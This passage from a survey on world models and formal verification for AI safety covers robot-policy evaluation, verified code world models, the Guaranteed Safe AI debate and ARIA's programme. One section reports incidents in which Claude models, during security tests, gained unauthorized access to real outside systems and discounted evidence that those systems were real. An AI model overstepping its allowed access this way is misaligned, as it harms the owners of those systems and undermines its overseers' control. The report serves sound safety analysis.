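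Djaffal and colleagues also tested more open-ended situations, such as the allocation of scarce resources. In the nine situations that they used to compare language models, four of the five models made the opposite mistake, covering only 21 to 38% of the expected features, although most of what they included was justified (precision of 0.77 to 0.86). Omissions are more dangerous for a safety proof because a missing outcome may lead the verifier to approve a harmful plan, while extra outcomes usually only make it stricter. Invented actions can also be dangerous, because a plan may rely on an action that is not available in reality.

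Irrelevant wording may also affect the result. In 14 scenarios involving cultural norms, Djaffal and colleagues compared descriptions with and without the country's name. Naming the country lowered the structural score for four of the five language models, by up to 0.14, but changed the checklist scores by at most 0.02. They generated only one world model for each combination, so chance may explain part of the difference.

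### World models as verified code

People who already know the rules of a domain can ask a language model to turn those rules into a program. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) describes such a program, which calculates the next state from the current state and an action. Software accepts the program only if it has the required form and satisfies the declared invariants (conditions that must always hold) on a set of test cases. A second language model can also check the program against the rules.

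Schwoebel and colleagues tested the method on three small worlds, including a triage queue in which waiting patients can deteriorate, and compared the programs with hand-written versions. The accepted programs reproduced all 24 runs of 20 steps exactly. A language model that predicted each next state directly completed no run without an error, because its errors built up from step to step. The programs correctly answered every test question far outside the usual range of conditions, while a neural network trained on 10,000 examples got none of them right.

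A program can pass the checks without following the rules. When Schwoebel and colleagues used a weaker language model, the checks accepted every program, but none handled all the special cases correctly. Schwoebel and colleagues restrict the method to domains that people can specify in symbols, such as inventories and schedules. If a program follows its rules exactly, they attribute any remaining error to the specification and to perception, the step that turns raw observations into the model's variables. To use the triage model in a real hospital, for example, someone would have to measure how quickly waiting patients deteriorate.

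### Learned models of robots and objects

Nobody can write complete rules for how a robot's gripper will move a cloth or a cup, so developers train neural networks on video to predict what the robot's camera will show after each action. They hope to use these world models to evaluate policies, the programs that control the robot, because trials on real robots are slow and expensive.

Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, found that their model ranked policies in the right order. It reproduced the robot arm's movements well but had difficulty simulating realistic interactions between the arm and objects. The model therefore appears to have a wider domain of validity for predicting the arm's position than for predicting whether the robot picked something up, which is usually what the user needs to know.

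*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between the predicted and real success rates of six robot policies, each tested in the same 90 sessions. For each session, the world model generated a video from only the first image and the policy's actions, and the language model GPT-5 judged from the video whether the robot had succeeded. With only six policies, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.85 to just under 1.

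Correlation does not detect a constant error. Suppose three policies succeed 20, 40 and 60% of the time in reality, and 40, 60 and 80% in the world model. The correlation is 1, but every prediction is 20 points too high. Such a model is good enough to choose the best policy, but not to decide whether that policy is reliable enough to use. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) lists policies' ranking, predicted success and risk profile as separate things a world model should preserve.

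In several tests, world models overestimated how well robot policies would perform. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both world models tested made tasks easier for the policies than they were in reality. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also reports slightly higher scores in simulation. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 with real success rates, and describes how generated videos can cause large errors by showing successes that would not happen in reality.

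*DreamTrue* (2026) measures this effect on three tasks for two-armed robots, with four policies and two levels of difficulty. A line fitted to the results of a baseline world model gives a success rate of about 9% for a policy that never succeeds, because the generated videos showed the robot completing grasps that had failed. An improved model cut the average error in the success rate from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. Its overall bias was 0.4 points because its errors nearly cancelled across the 24 combinations, but a prediction for a single combination could still be quite inaccurate. These errors were measured against a physics simulator, so they do not include any error in how the simulator represents real robots.

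The real success rates are uncertain too. *PlayWorld* used 20 real trials per policy. If a policy succeeds half the time, 20 trials measure its success rate only to within about 22 percentage points at 95% confidence. *Persistent Robot World Models* used five real trials for each combination of task and policy.

These tests also provide little evidence about unfamiliar conditions. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* took its starting positions from the world model's own training distribution. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a world model may rank a new policy wrongly if the policy reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the model.

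When a world model is used to choose the best of many policies, it is more likely to overestimate the chosen one. Suppose 20 policies all succeed 50% of the time, and the world model's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The policy that looks best will appear to succeed about 69% of the time. The search for a high-pass filter similarly selected a design that looked good only in simulation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey, *Towards Safe World Models*, that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish safety. They add that when a world model serves as an evaluator, its value as evidence depends on whether it is independent enough of the system under test and whether its simulated conditions cover the intended use.

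### A false test condition

Tests of AI systems also depend on conditions that somebody has to check. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security tests. The models' prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment online. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner. Anthropic found that the models had tended to discount evidence that the systems were real, which it considers a fault in the models. It also believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. One can interpret the incidents as the failure of an experimental frame,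 although Anthropic does not describe them in Zeigler's terms. The absence of internet access was a stated condition of the experiment, and an acceptor that monitored the connection would have rejected the runs.

### The dispute over feasibility

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that the most serious AI threats involve people, biology and society, which nobody can model precisely enough for a proof. Dickson holds that the only way to predict precisely how a new virus would affect a person is to simulate the virus and the whole body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

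Dickson adds that modelers would lack the starting data even if they had the equations. Mapping one-millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. If a chatbot gave a user misinformation, modelers would not know whose minds to model, because the user could pass it on to anyone.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects more generally that the framework moves the safety problem without solving it, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer to spend the effort on analysing specific threats directly.

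Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, answers both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She agrees that the guarantees concern a model, but argues that the model only has to be a sound overapproximation, meaning it allows for everything that can really happen. For example, a model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the exact value. Martinez Suñe replies to Dickson that the framework does not require a failure rate of 0%, because the specification can set a limit on the probability of harm.

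Engineering practice supports Ammann on how much precision a guarantee needs. Gatland's bounds for the pendulum and the margins in criticality safety are useful without an exact prediction, so the difficulty of simulating every cell does not by itself rule out a guarantee. But a conservative bound still needs empirical evidence. For viruses, Ammann suggests checking whether any viral protein could help the virus enter a human cell, which would not require a model of the whole body. She accepts that this would reject some useful gene therapies. The test would also need a reliable model of every relevant protein interaction, and Dickson notes that DNA can cause harm in more than one way.

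Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the framework paper, proposes a narrower guarantee in a comment on Ammann's post. A biosafety board would approve a list of safe DNA sequences, and the proof would show only that a synthesis machine cannot make anything else. The proof would not have to cover human biology, but the board would still have to judge which sequences are safe.

The objection is strongest for individual people. Ammann concedes that the approach is less suited to problems that depend on what individuals do, unless their differences average out over large numbers, and that it is not promising for chatbots. A commenter on her post asked how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Ammann's post describes limiting an AI system's influence by accepting an answer only with a proof that it is the unique correct solution. The system can then only give that answer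 or decline, so each use conveys at most one bit of information. Another commenter suggested also capping the number of uses, but acknowledged that nobody knows a safe cap. A thousand uses would convey up to 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of ordinary text. The limit reduces the problem but does not remove it, because whether that much text could manipulate someone is an empirical question about people.

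A critic who attended the workshop where the framework paper was drafted objects that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the risks of general AI systems to argue that it is important. Ammann replies that many narrow applications could together have a wide effect, for example by protecting power grids and water supplies. The experiments with verified code support the claim that formal models can work in narrow domains with known rules, but do not show that the approach extends to a power grid, where someone would also have to establish how far the real equipment can deviate from the rules.

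The same critic argues that if a system's guarantee were real, there would be no point in monitoring the system at run time. That argument applies only to an unconditional guarantee, not to one that depends on a world model's assumptions.

Ammann and Dickson also disagree about how much AI will help with modeling. Dickson expects AI to help more with proofs than with building models, at least until AI systems are already too dangerous for this to matter. Ammann expects AI assistants to suggest parts of a model, find gaps and produce counterexamples, while human experts remain responsible for the result. Djaffal and colleagues found that language models produced valid code more reliably than they produced faithful models, which partly supports Dickson. But they tested first drafts without expert review, so they did not test the process Ammann proposes.

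### ARIA's programme and published domain statements

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA originally planned to show that AI could work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers". In its revised thesis of May 2026, ARIA considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely and focuses instead on making society more resilient. It also moved £18 million from training specialized AI systems to tools for modeling and verification.

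The change reduced the programme's near-term work on physical systems. ARIA cancelled a planned second round of funding for applications that combine software with physical processes, but is letting the first-round projects finish. In one of these, a study of pharmaceutical supply chains, the team interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the supply-chain processes. ARIA attributes the change to rapid progress in AI, which disproved its assumption that high-risk systems might not become openly available. Dalrymple has moved from directing the programme to advising it.

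ARIA's *Funded projects* lists some of the theory projects as closed and others as active, and funding is still open for cybersecurity. ARIA intends to return to richer physical systems as the tools mature. It also plans tools that help people audit a model's assumptions and check incoming observations against the model.

Complete domain-of-validity statements for AI world models are hard to find. Schwoebel and colleagues declare the variables, actions, rules and invariants of their code worlds, which covers much of what a user needs to know about the model itself. But they compare each program with hand-written rules, so their evidence does not provide an error bound for a real hospital or warehouse. The reliability estimates Delgrange proposes for learned world models could fill part of this gap, but they are still only a research agenda.

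Developers could already write part of a domain-of-validity statement from their test results. For *DreamTrue*, the quantity of interest would be a policy's success rate, and the tested conditions would be the three tasks, two difficulty levels and four policies. The evidence would be the comparison with a physics simulator, where the average error was 7.1 points. A user would still have to choose a tolerance, and someone would have to repeat the comparison on real robots.
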